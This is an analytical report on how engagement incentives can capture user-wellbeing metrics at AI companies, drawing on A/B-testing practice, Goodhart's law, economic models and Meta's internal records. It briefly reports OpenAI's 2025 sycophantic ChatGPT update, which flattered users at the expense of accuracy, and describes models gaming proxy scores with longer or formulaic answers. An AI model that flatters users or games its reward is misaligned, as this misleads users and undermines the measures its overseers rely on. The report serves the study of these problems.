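# Whether user-wellbeing metrics at AI companies resist capture by engagement incentives

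## What wellbeing metrics are and how one could be captured

A wellbeing metric is any number a company uses to track whether its product helps or harms the people who use it. OpenAI, which makes the AI assistant ChatGPT, published several in 2025, including an estimate of how many people show signs of emotional reliance, its term for unhealthy dependence on an assistant or attachment to it. Social media companies had tried similar measures years earlier. All of these companies also track engagement, or how much people use a product, with measures such as time spent, messages sent, return visits, and daily and weekly active users. They like to announce these figures. For example, OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports all-time highs in daily and weekly users while explaining how the company makes money.

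Engagement and wellbeing metrics can conflict. Someone who talks to an assistant for four hours every night scores very well on engagement, but may be a cause for concern by any measure of wellbeing. Which metric the company then acts on depends on how it makes decisions.

### How a software company steers by numbers

A company's top metric is its north star, the number it tells staff to raise above all others. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) describes north stars as central to how Airbnb, Uber and Google operate. OpenAI gave its staff a new one in December 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* that the company's president, Greg Brockman, named it in a memo as "time-discounted revenue", which counts money soon for more than money later. He classed weekly users, of whom OpenAI has 1.2 billion, as a proxy metric. A proxy is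 a measurable quantity that stands in for what one cares about, and weekly users had been standing in for revenue.

Companies rely on proxy metrics because their north-star metrics barely change in most experiments. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) explains the problem from inside Netflix. A subscription service wants to keep its subscribers and can see who has left by the end of an experiment, but almost any single change to the product affects retention so slightly that only a very large experiment would detect it. Engagement responds more visibly, so staff measure engagement and infer the effect on retention. Chou proposes judging each change by a weighted sum, Z = aP + (1 − a)Y, where P is the measured effect on the proxy, Y is the measured effect on the north star, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. The weight on the proxy should shrink as experiments get larger,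 and grow the more closely the proxy has tracked the north star in past experiments. The scheme is sensible, but it is entirely about the business, since P and Y both measure people only as customers.

The experiment is usually an A/B test, which gives two random groups of users different versions of a product and compares them. Most tests track several metrics, some of which are guardrails. A guardrail metric need not rise, but it should block a launch if it falls too far. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify defines "too far". The team picks a margin in advance, and the change passes only if the data rule out, with statistical confidence, a fall as large as that margin. A change therefore fails if the test is too small to tell. In the paper's example, a team wants people to play more minutes of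 music and uses podcast minutes as the guardrail, so that music does not grow at the expense of podcasts. The team also watches the share of users whose app crashes.

That example does not involve the listeners' wellbeing. "Guardrail" describes a metric's statistical role, and a wellbeing metric has that role only if a company chooses to give it one.

A company also has to decide how much decline in the metric to accept. If it only checks that each launch stays within a 1% margin, ten launches that each lower the metric by half a percent can all pass, and together they lower it by about 5%. Spotify therefore runs a further test that flags any statistically significant decline, even one within the margin. A company can also keep a holdout, a random group of users who get none of the new changes for months, to measure the combined effect of those changes.

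A guardrail metric can fall without stopping a launch. *AgentX* (2026) describes a system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou in which AI agents propose changes to the recommendation feed, write the code and judge the A/B tests. Its guardrail thresholds are "attention signals, not absolute blocks". A severe fall stops a launch, but a moderate one sends it to human review, where it can still pass if the gain is large enough. The system only monitors some other metrics. It also combines several business objectives into one score, so a gain on one can offset a loss on another. Noise is a decent reason for this flexibility. If a company ran twenty independent guardrails, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, nearly two in three harmless changes would trip at least one. But if a fall in wellbeing can be traded against other gains, a profitable enough change can launch despite it.

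AI companies have extra steps because they can test a model before any user sees it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks that a new version of ChatGPT went through before its full release that spring. Staff ran the model on fixed sets of test questions. Experienced employees chatted with it, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a launch, though they dealt mostly with malicious users. The last check was a small A/B test, which looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

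In April 2025 an OpenAI update went through this whole process and was still badly sycophantic: it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It did well on the fixed tests, and users in the A/B test liked it, but some of the expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted the test results over the testers' doubts, launched the update, and began withdrawing it within days. The company had researchers working on emotional reliance at the time, but their work was not part of the launch process. Afterwards it promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B test results are good.

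### Four kinds of wellbeing metric

The easiest wellbeing metric to produce is a score of the model's answers. The company collects difficult conversations, has the model reply, and counts how many replies meet a written standard. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that a new model scored 97% on emotional reliance, compared with 50% for its predecessor, and that OpenAI is adding reliance to its standard safety tests for future releases. The company can easily repeat this kind of test and run it before launch, but the score doesn't measure whether users' lives improve.

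Estimates of how many users show a sign of harm measure wellbeing more directly. OpenAI put the share of weekly users with possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT at around 0.15%. If the same rate held among the 1.2 billion weekly users of late 2026, that would be 1.8 million people. But such a small rate is hard to use as a guardrail, because detecting a change in it takes a very large experiment. The standard formula for the size of an experiment, which Chou also uses, is n = 2(z + 0.84)²ω/τ², where n is the number of users in each group, z the threshold for significance, ω the variance between users and τ the effect to be detected. For an 80% chance of detecting that an update had raised the 0.15% by a tenth, a company would need roughly 820,000 users in each group (at the usual one-sided 5% threshold). That assumes a perfect detector, and OpenAI says it has to tolerate false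 positives to catch enough of the real cases. A company of OpenAI's size could run such a test, but a small pre-launch trial would miss the change.

A company can survey its users about their wellbeing, for example by asking a random sample whether the past month's use left them better or worse off, or whether they would like to use the product less. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, note that some recommendation platforms have tried to build wellbeing metrics from direct user feedback. Surveys are slow, and people can misjudge how a habit affects them, but surveys are the only kind of metric here that can record a user's own considered view.

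Other measures are behavioural, such as time spent late at night, very long sessions and failed attempts to stop. In August 2025 ChatGPT began to suggest breaks during long sessions, which treats session length as a sign of trouble. The sign is very rough, because a four-hour session might come from a lonely person who has stopped seeing friends or from a student with an exam in the morning.

These kinds of metric also differ in how directly they conflict with engagement. Meeting a target for less late-night use reduces engagement, at least during those hours, but a company may be able to improve its scores on test conversations without reducing engagement at all. A company under commercial pressure would probably be more comfortable with the test scores, which is a reason to look hardest at what they leave out.

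### Capture

A wellbeing metric is captured when it stops constraining decisions. Economists use the term for regulators that end up serving the industry they oversee. This report applies it to metrics, which can be captured without anyone intending it.

A wellbeing metric can be captured when the company ignores it and goes ahead with a launch even though everyone can see that the metric has got worse. The sycophancy episode was similar, in that OpenAI overrode its testers' doubts, but it wasn't a case of capture because OpenAI had no launch metric for sycophancy.

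A wellbeing metric can be captured through redefinition, when the company changes what counts as harm and the figure improves without any change for users. This is hard to spot because honest revisions look the same from outside. OpenAI warned in October 2025 that its methods would keep evolving and that later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones. The definitions probably do need more work, since the clinicians who graded its models' answers agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time, but a company would give the same explanation for a redefinition that merely suited it.

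A company can also set the metric so loosely that it never constrains a decision, by allowing a wide margin, making exceptions easy to get, or using test conversations that every recent model passes. Or it can keep the metric for publicity, citing it in blog posts and to legislators but not consulting it when deciding what to ship.

Where does an honest mistake end and capture begin? Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, has a useful answer. Lange argues that developers of assistants owe users duties like those a trustee owes a beneficiary, and separates signals that track real benefit to users, which a developer may optimise freely, from engagement metrics, which put the developer's interest in conflict with the user's. Satisfaction ratings lie in between. To rely on them is at first a question of competence, because they are an imperfect proxy. It becomes a question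 of loyalty when the developer knows how the proxy fails and leaves it alone because the correction would cost engagement. That seems the right place for the line, but it turns on what a company knew and why it held back, and outsiders can rarely see either. They have to go by signs. Four of them count in favour of a metric:

1. It has changed a decision at a cost to engagement. The company delayed a launch, say, or withdrew a feature that people were using heavily.
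2. Its definition is stable. If the company revises it, it reports the old and new versions side by side for long enough that readers can compare them.
3. The company publishes bad results, preferably before it has a fix to announce. (OpenAI's 50% for its earlier model appeared in the same post as the 97% for the new one.)
4. Outsiders can check it. Lange would want reviewers who have no commercial tie to the developer, who can see its training data and monitoring systems, and who have the authority to publish what they find.

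The most important test is whether a metric has ever led a company to give up engagement. A metric could have a fixed definition, a full public record and an outside auditor, and still never have stopped anything. This test is also the hardest to apply. Companies seldom explain the launches they cancelled, and a metric that has never reduced engagement may be captured or may never have conflicted with engagement. People disagree about how often that conflict should arise.

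### Whether the incentives conflict

OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) makes the case that they mostly agree. "Our goals are aligned with yours", the company told its users: people whom ChatGPT genuinely helps will want more of it and will go on subscribing. OpenAI said it cared less about time spent than about whether people left having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign it worked. There is real commercial logic here. A subscriber pays the same fee for ten minutes as for ten hours, and the ten hours cost more to serve, whereas a video feed that lives on advertising earns something from every extra minute. If this is right, a wellbeing metric works much like quality control. It warns the company about customers it is going to lose, and the company will want to listen. (The argument weakens as advertising grows, and Constantin reports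 that OpenAI's ad business is growing fast.)

The opposing view is that what holds people's attention often differs from what they would choose on reflection. Denton and colleagues, most of them at Google, argue that developers train assistants on what users prefer in the moment and assume that this predicts what will benefit them over time. They point to recommendation feeds, which platforms first optimized for clicks and likes. Platforms then saw that these diverged from users' longer-term interests and moved to "long-term value", which they mostly measured by whether people kept coming back. But people also come back to things that are bad for them. Rijo (2026) reports in *Low-quality content never dented Meta's ad numbers, Horwitz tells BBC* that an internal Meta memo described users who distrusted the company but kept logging in. Distrusting a company is not the same as being harmed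 by it, so the memo proves little by itself, but it is evidence against treating a return visit as an endorsement.

The dispute is largely about that return visit. OpenAI said that it tracks how regularly people come back, and it treats a return as evidence that they found ChatGPT useful. This is plausible when people use the tool to read a lab result or plan a trip. The inference fails for people who return because they are dependent, since the data doesn't distinguish them from users who are well served. It may also fail for satisfied professionals. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of expertise, and those doctors would presumably have counted as a success under a retention metric.

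The second view also has a problem, because somebody has to decide what users would choose on reflection. If the company decides, it is overruling adults about their own lives. Denton and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism, and that standards of wellbeing vary between cultures. They do not want to replace users' preferences with one fixed idea of the good, but this leaves open how a developer should weigh a preference against a harm that the user does not recognise.

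Timing is a problem even for a company that sincerely holds the first view. Badly served users may eventually leave, so the incentives may agree over five years, but product teams make decisions using evidence from much shorter periods. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* found that the more sensitive a proxy is in the short term, the less well it detects long-term movements in the north star. In his memo, Brockman told OpenAI's staff to plan around six months rather than two years.

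## Why engagement pressure can defeat a wellbeing metric

A company that wants its users to do well can still ship a series of changes that leave them worse off. Explanations usually start with Goodhart's law, commonly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." The British economist Charles Goodhart's own wording, in a 1975 work on monetary policy, was narrower. He wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*).

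The law applies to both engagement and wellbeing metrics at an AI company. Engagement is a proxy for how much good the product does, and a wellbeing metric is a proxy for how users' lives are going. Pressure to raise either number can break its link with what it is meant to measure.

### How proxies fail

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways a metric can fail when people optimize for it. The mildest is regressional. Suppose a team tests fifty versions of a model and ships the one with the best wellbeing score. That score will reflect both quality and luck, and if luck varies as much between versions as real quality does, only about half of the winner's lead is real. This happens with any imperfect measure, but picking the top scorer is still better than picking at random.

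Extremal failures are worse. They happen when a company learns from ordinary cases how a measure relates to its goal, then pushes the measure into a range where the relationship no longer holds. Among people who use an assistant for ten to thirty minutes a day, longer use may well mean more help, but the company can infer very little from that about someone who uses it for six hours.

In the causal version, the company raises the score without improving what the score is meant to measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a model that scores answers may learn to favour length, and training against that score then produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, if caring answers often mention friends and doctors, a model trained against a wellbeing score could learn to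 mention them every time, even when that doesn't help the user.

Adversarial failures involve people who have goals of their own. A product team that has an engagement target and must also keep a wellbeing survey score above some threshold might start showing the survey only after conversations that went well. This would raise the score without making users any better off.

How much damage follows depends on the gap between the measure and the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when pushing the measure further becomes useless and strong when it becomes harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the gap takes extreme values. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the gap to be related to the goal. They write M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G the goal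 and ξ the gap. If G and ξ follow bell curves, then among cases where M exceeds some high threshold m, the average value of G is roughly

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

Here a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the gap, and c is their covariance. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the gap, which keeps the fraction positive, so increasing M still helps. Without that assumption, the fraction can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so each extra unit of engagement comes with a quarter of a unit less benefit, as in a product whose most engaging features tend to benefit people least.

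There is some evidence that engagement and wellbeing conflict in content feeds. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, many of whom had found that content quality and predicted engagement were negatively correlated. Quality isn't the same as wellbeing, though, and nobody has published equivalent figures for AI assistants.

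### When a company can measure only one of its goals well

Goodhart's law doesn't explain why a company that cares about both engagement and wellbeing would push much harder on engagement. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) offer an explanation in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, with teachers as their main example. Suppose a school pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which measure basic skills fairly well but curiosity hardly at all. Critics of such schemes said that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and drill for the test, and Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out when the critics are right.

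A product team is in much the same position. It can work on engagement (task 1) or wellbeing (task 2), and the company pays a bonus of α₁ for each unit of measured engagement. If the company can't measure wellbeing at all, the best bonus is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + r·σ₁²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are what an extra unit of each kind of work is worth to the company. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each kind gets harder as the team does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much harder work on one kind makes the other. The parameter r is the team's dislike of unpredictable pay, and σ₁² is the noise in the engagement measure.

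The numerator matters most. Each extra unit of work on engagement takes C₁₂/C₂₂ units of work away from wellbeing, and the company loses B₂ for each unit taken away. Suppose engagement can be measured perfectly, so the denominator is 1, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5. If a unit of either kind of work is worth 1, the best bonus for engagement is 0.5, half of what it would be if the tasks didn't compete. If wellbeing work is worth 2 and engagement work is still worth 1, the best bonus is zero, even though the company wants engagement and can measure it exactly.

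A company with a noisy wellbeing measure can reward wellbeing a little, but the noisier the measure, the less the company should reward either wellbeing or engagement. Yet the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, finds that in many cases platforms tie employees' performance metrics and incentives strongly to engagement. Cunningham (2023) notes in *Ranking by Engagement* that individual teams often have targets for raising engagement in the short run.

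The paper also offers remedies besides weaker bonuses. An employer can give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, which here would mean a separate wellbeing team. But a single change to a model affects both engagement and wellbeing, so the two teams would fight over the same launches. An employer can also restrict what workers do, which is useful when results are hard to measure but conduct is easy to see. For instance, a company could ban messages that make users feel guilty for leaving, and enforce the ban without measuring anyone's wellbeing.

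This analysis assumes that the company wants both engagement and user wellbeing. If B₂ is close to zero, large engagement bonuses are the right policy for the company, and better measurement won't change that.

### Using a product more and valuing it less

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a company that has no profit motive and wants only what is best for its users. The company still misjudges what they want because it infers this from what they do. The paper compares it to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

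The user in the model has a reflective self and an impulsive self, and goes through content one item at a time. While the reflective self is interested, each item is worth v̄ on average, and it takes up time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each item the reflective self stays interested with probability q. But the impulsive self moves on to the next item automatically with probability p, whether or not the reflective self has had enough. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". The expected net value of a session, S, and its expected length, T, are

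S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first part of S comes from the items that the user wanted, and the second part is the time lost afterwards. The reflective self also decides whether to open the product at all, and stays away if S would be negative. With v̄ = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, more moreish content has these effects:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session (T) | Net value to the user (S) |
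|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| above 0.8 | 0 | 0 (the user has quit) |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that sessions are always longest at exactly the point where the product is worth nothing to the user, if items differ only in moreishness (how much they make the user want another) or if more moreish items are also somewhat more valuable. The company would see engagement climb steadily until users abruptly left.

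The company can't tell from session length alone how much users benefit. If moreishness is zero and q is 0.8, sessions also last five items on average, but each session is worth 10 to the user instead of 1.

Engagement is a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. If moreishness p never exceeds α, and the value of content stays within β of some typical v₀, the user loses at most 2βT + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α) when engagement is maximised, where T is the user's ideal session length. For α = β = 0.05, v₀ = 3 and T = 2, the loss is at most 0.36 out of about 4. If α rises to 0.5, the possible loss is 3.25, which is most of the value.

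The model describes a feed, where the next item arrives by itself. Someone using an assistant has to type the next message, which gives the reflective self a chance to stop. In an extension of the model, having to choose interrupts the impulse, but previews of what comes next can set it off again. So an assistant that answers a tax question is probably not very moreish, while one that ends every answer with a tempting offer might be. Engagement can also rise because a product takes longer to do the same job, such as teaching something in a long series of videos when one short video would have been enough. An assistant that spreads an answer over ten messages raises engagement in this way even if nobody finds it moreish.

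### Twenty small harms

Even if a company measures wellbeing directly and makes it a guardrail in every A/B test, the guardrail can still fail for arithmetic reasons.

Suppose a company ships up to twenty changes in a year, each of which raises engagement but lowers wellbeing by 0.01 standard deviations. A standard deviation is the typical spread in wellbeing scores between users. The company tests each change with a wellbeing survey that gets about 5,000 answers in each group, which gives a standard error of 0.02. It blocks any change that shows a statistically significant fall in wellbeing, using the conventional 5% two-sided test.

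The measured fall is significant only if it exceeds 1.96 × 0.02, or about 0.039. That is nearly four times the real fall, so the test detects each harmful change only about 7% of the time. On average, eighteen or nineteen of the twenty changes ship, and wellbeing falls by nearly 0.19 standard deviations. The chance that the guardrail stops none of the twenty is more than one in five.

Engagement doesn't have this problem, because the company logs it for every user. With a million users in each group, the standard error would be about 0.0014, so even a gain of 0.01 would be easy to detect.

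The company could run bigger surveys, but detecting a fall of 0.01 80% of the time would take about 157,000 responses in each group. It could also require each test to rule out a fall larger than a set margin before a change ships, as Spotify does. With a margin of 0.05 and a one-sided 5% test, about thirteen of the twenty harmful changes would still ship, which is an improvement. But the rule would also block about a fifth of harmless changes, and product teams would strongly dislike it.

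The numbers are invented, but real experiments have the same problem. At the 2024 workshop, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that ranking changes seldom affect satisfaction or wellbeing enough for a typical experiment to measure. Many of those effects may be zero or positive. If the harms and benefits were random, they would roughly cancel out over a year, and the guardrail's weakness wouldn't matter much. But a company that selects changes for raising engagement will accumulate harm if those changes also tend to lower wellbeing, even slightly.

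A company can measure the total fall in wellbeing if it keeps a holdout group all year and then compares that group with everyone else. With the same standard error of 0.02, a fall of 0.19 is more than nine standard errors, too large to mistake for noise. Adding up the results of the twenty separate tests would work less well because their errors accumulate too. The sum would have a standard error of about 0.09, so the same fall would be only about two standard errors and barely detectable.

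Platforms already use holdouts to set team goals over six to twelve months, but Cunningham and colleagues list the typical measures as impressions, daily users and content quality. The company also has to survey the holdout about wellbeing and follow up with people who have quit, or the worst-affected users may drop out of the comparison. Even then, the holdout doesn't show which launch caused the harm, so someone has to be willing to re-examine, and perhaps undo, a year of work that raised engagement.

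### Whether long-run retention removes the conflict

Maybe companies are looking at the wrong kind of engagement. A company that wanted people to still be using its product in two years would presumably have to treat them well. Cunningham argues that platforms care about engagement only as a means to an end, and would choose retention if the two conflicted. He adds that platforms correct for low-quality content because it typically hurts retention.

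Some long experiments support him. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, collected several from a workshop of 26 experts. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and overtaken that of a holdout group. Facebook took some quality terms, including its clickbait penalty, out of the ranking for a random group of users. After a month that group was more active by most measures, and after two years it was less active. (Facebook's experiment with fewer notifications reversed in a similar way.)

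The inconsistent-preferences model also supports retention as a metric, up to a point, because the reflective self decides whether to come back. With the same numbers as in the table, a user returns only if W, the value of their time elsewhere, is below 3 when moreishness is zero, below 2 when it is 0.5, and below 1.2 when it is 0.75. As the product gets more moreish, people with better things to do leave first. A company that tracked only session length would see no problem, but one that also counted returning users would see their number fall. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend tracking both.

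But the people who stay are the ones with the worst alternatives, and an assistant might make those alternatives worse. The model leaves this out because it assumes that users don't change or form habits. At a moreishness of 0.5, someone whose time elsewhere has a value (W) of 2.5 stays away. If they drift away from friends, partly because of earlier use, and W falls to 1, they come back, and the formula now gives each session a net value of 3. Retention has improved because the rest of the person's life has got worse. Denton and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companions can make human relationships feel less satisfying and more effortful, so this could happen in practice.

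Leaving an assistant can also be hard. Lange points out that long-term users build up a conversational history, personal settings and an emotional investment. Some will stay with a product they would not choose again. Lange includes retention among the metrics that can put a developer's loyalty in doubt.

Most of the experts at the 2026 workshop thought effects rarely reverse between the short and the long run. In 200 Netflix tests, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. This helps companies predict retention from short tests, but it weakens the idea that retention protects users. If a longer test changes only one decision in twenty, a company aiming for retention will mostly launch the same things as one relying on short-term results. The reversals may be concentrated in the cases that matter most, such as clickbait and games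 that charge players too aggressively. Two months may also be too short to see them, and few platforms have many experiments that last longer.

Retention also responds slowly. According to Sigerson and colleagues, a change to a social media feed takes about a month to produce half of its eventual effect on daily users. If the effect builds up smoothly, a one-week test would measure about 15% of it. Teams therefore go back to predicting retention from clicks, likes and return visits in the first week, which brings back the proxy problem. Sigerson and colleagues think something similar may happen when a chatbot's model or instructions change.

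Retention can also hide harm to a small group. If the 0.15% of ChatGPT users with possible signs of heightened attachment all left, a change that retained slightly more of the other users would offset the loss. If they stayed because they were dependent, retention would go up.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) proposes that platforms instead target what people want when they think carefully about their future. Platforms would learn this by asking users directly or by using signals that take deliberate effort to give. This target is closer to wellbeing than retention is, but it brings back noisy surveys, and with them the twenty-launch problem.

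Using retention as the target can remove most of the conflict between engagement and wellbeing when people return because they have thought about it, can leave easily, and have alternatives that the product doesn't damage. The company also has to track users long enough to see them leave, and enough people have to be harmed for their departures to affect the total. An assistant that people use to fix code or fill in tax forms probably comes close to meeting these conditions. A companion for lonely people could fail all of them, and its retention might still be high.

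## How social media companies treated wellbeing measures in ranking and launch decisions

Social media companies have faced these problems in real products, and there is a detailed record for Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave a large collection of Meta's internal documents to Congress and the press. School districts and states that are suing the company have since obtained many more. This section focuses on Meta partly because outsiders have read much less of what other companies wrote internally.

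Many of the documents also reach the public through litigants trying to win a case. The school districts' brief, *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), quotes hundreds of them, often a sentence at a time. The quotations are evidence of what employees wrote, but the districts' claims about Meta's knowledge and motives are allegations. In a parallel case brought by states, the judge refused in 2026 to rule for Meta without a trial. Her *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California) made no finding on whether particular statements by Meta were deceptive, because neither side had identified the statements at issue.

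### "Meaningful social interactions"

In 2015 Facebook asked people to rate what they saw in their feeds. It learned that they often cared about stories they had not liked, shared or commented on, so it began to count how long they spent on each one, as Yu and Tas explained in *Taking Into Account Time Spent on Stories* (2015). By late 2017 it worried that people were passively watching too much video, so it started showing fewer viral videos. This cut use by about 50 million hours a day, Inverse reported from an earnings call. That is roughly two minutes for each of the 1.4 billion people who used Facebook daily at the time.

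A bigger change followed in January 2018, when chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favour interaction with friends and family, which research suggested was better for wellbeing than passive viewing. He said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used leaked documents to reconstruct what happened next.

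Facebook scored posts by the "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) they produced. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text five, and a significant comment, message or reshare thirty. Facebook then adjusted the points with multipliers based on how the people involved were connected. Before multipliers, a post with 200 likes and 5 significant comments would score 350, and a post with 20 likes and 40 significant but furious comments would score 1,220.

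KEYT reports that Facebook, in choosing these weights, surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful, and that they cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. The formula used relationships only as a multiplier on points for the type of interaction, so a long enough argument between strangers could still score very well.

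The company had a commercial motive too. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people were posting less about their own lives, and staff feared that users would eventually leave. In an internal training video, an employee linked wellbeing to retention, saying that people would probably quit an app that was bad for them.

The change worked commercially. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly, and the number of daily users mostly improved in tests in August 2018. The drop in time spent may not have lasted long. A Facebook document from the first half of 2019, quoted in the school districts' brief, showed time per daily user growing and ahead of the company's goal.

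Users found posts from close connections more meaningful, but when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many said the quality of their feeds had declined. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained that the formula rewarded his site's most divisive articles. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to go from 50% negative posts to 80%. Publishers and parties had their own reasons to complain (BuzzFeed's traffic had just dropped 13%), but Facebook's researchers reached similar conclusions and wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshares. This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, in which outsiders learn what a metric rewards and produce more of it.

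Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president, replied that people will exploit any optimization and that the company had an integrity team to deal with this. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said partisan divisions had been growing since long before Facebook existed. That's true, but it doesn't address the complaint that the formula had made the feed angrier.

The integrity team had proposed fixes, including a reduction in "downstream MSI", a boost for posts that were likely to collect comments and shares as they passed through a chain of reshares. Reducing the boost cut the spread of false content in early tests, and in the spring of 2020 Facebook reduced it for civic and health posts. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, asked Zuckerberg to go further. According to her notes from April 2020, he was open to testing but would not launch "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

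Facebook introduced its meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric in the name of wellbeing and announced that it would reduce engagement somewhat. About two years later, Facebook was using MSI as an engagement metric and didn't allow other fixes to lower it. This didn't require anyone to ignore or loosen the metric, which had counted comments and shares from the start. The company kept increasing both after its researchers warned that the wrong ones were going up.

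Facebook eventually made some of the fixes. It had counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes because a reaction suggested that the post had made a greater emotional impression (Nieman Lab, 2021). By September 2020 a reaction was worth between zero and two points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Backstrom said that for such topics the downsides of engagement-based metrics had come to outweigh the benefits.

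### Posts that users called "bad for the world"

The New York Times reported in November 2020 that Facebook had surveyed users that year on whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, and had found that posts with a large reach were more likely to be rated bad. Staff trained a model to predict the answers and used it to push the worst posts down the feed. People then saw fewer objectionable posts, but opened Facebook less often. According to an internal summary, the results were good except for the fall in sessions (visits to the app), which had prompted the team to try a different approach. The second version demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. It left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but didn't reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

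The team was trying to improve a measure of harm, with sessions as the guardrail, which reversed the usual arrangement. The survey had some effect, since users got a somewhat better feed, but the company would improve the feed only until people started visiting less. The Times gave no figures for either version, so it's hard to say how much of the benefit Facebook gave up.

Surveys were at a disadvantage in ranking and launch decisions, partly because their results are much noisier than usage logs. The school districts quote an employee who complained that survey metrics lacked "a level playing ground" with behavioural ones such as sessions.

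### Instagram's hidden like counts

In November 2019 Instagram and Facebook announced a trial, known internally as Project Daisy, that hid the number of likes on other people's posts but let users see the count on their own. The trial was meant to make teenagers less anxious about likes and less likely to compare themselves with others. Staff also hoped to signal that the company "cares about wellbeing", according to leaked documents that Harvard researchers analysed in *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* (2023).

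The documents include results from both apps, with confidence intervals:

| Effect of hiding like counts | Instagram | Facebook (Australia only) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.0% ± 0.9 | −0.23% ± 2.29 |
| Ad impressions in the feed | −0.06% ± 0.19 | −0.29% ± 0.27 |
| Ad clicks | −0.92% ± 0.30 | −0.43% ± 0.31 |
| Share of ads clicked | −0.61% ± 0.32 | −0.20% ± 0.27 |

On Instagram, the true loss of revenue could have been between 0.1% and 1.9%. Facebook's trial was too small to estimate the effect on revenue with much precision. Engagement on Instagram also fell, and the school districts cite a document reporting a 0.29% drop in time spent.

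Users in Instagram's trial of hiding like counts cared less about likes and reported benefits for themselves and others, though some missed using the counts to find popular posts. The school districts quote staff who called the feature one of the clearest things Instagram could do for wellbeing, and a document that reports a statistically significant fall in how often people compared likes. The research team was more cautious, saying that the findings did not strongly support a launch and that the case for one was "a judgment call", helped by enthusiastic responses from policymakers, the press and academics. Both accounts can be true, because hiding likes will almost certainly reduce how often people compare them, whether or not people feel much better overall.

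The team tentatively recommended launching the feature on Instagram in March 2020 and dropping it on Facebook, where older users had few worries about likes. Teenagers on Facebook had responded much like those on Instagram, but they were only about 5% of its users. The Instagram launch didn't happen then, and a later document discusses whether to launch after more research and adjustments or block the feature because it had missed commercial targets, including revenue. The feature came out in May 2021, fourteen months late, as a setting that people had to turn on. Instagram explained that hidden counts had been "beneficial for some, and annoying to others", so it was giving people a choice.

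There is a reasonable case for making the setting optional, but few users turned it on. The school districts cite an early adoption rate of 0.72%, and 3.48% among young users between January 2023 and March 2025. If those who opted in were typical users, a 1% revenue loss from hiding like counts for everyone would fall to less than 0.01% at the early rate, and the benefit would fall in proportion. The benefit might fall less if the people most harmed by like counts were more likely to find the setting, but most teenagers never look for settings.

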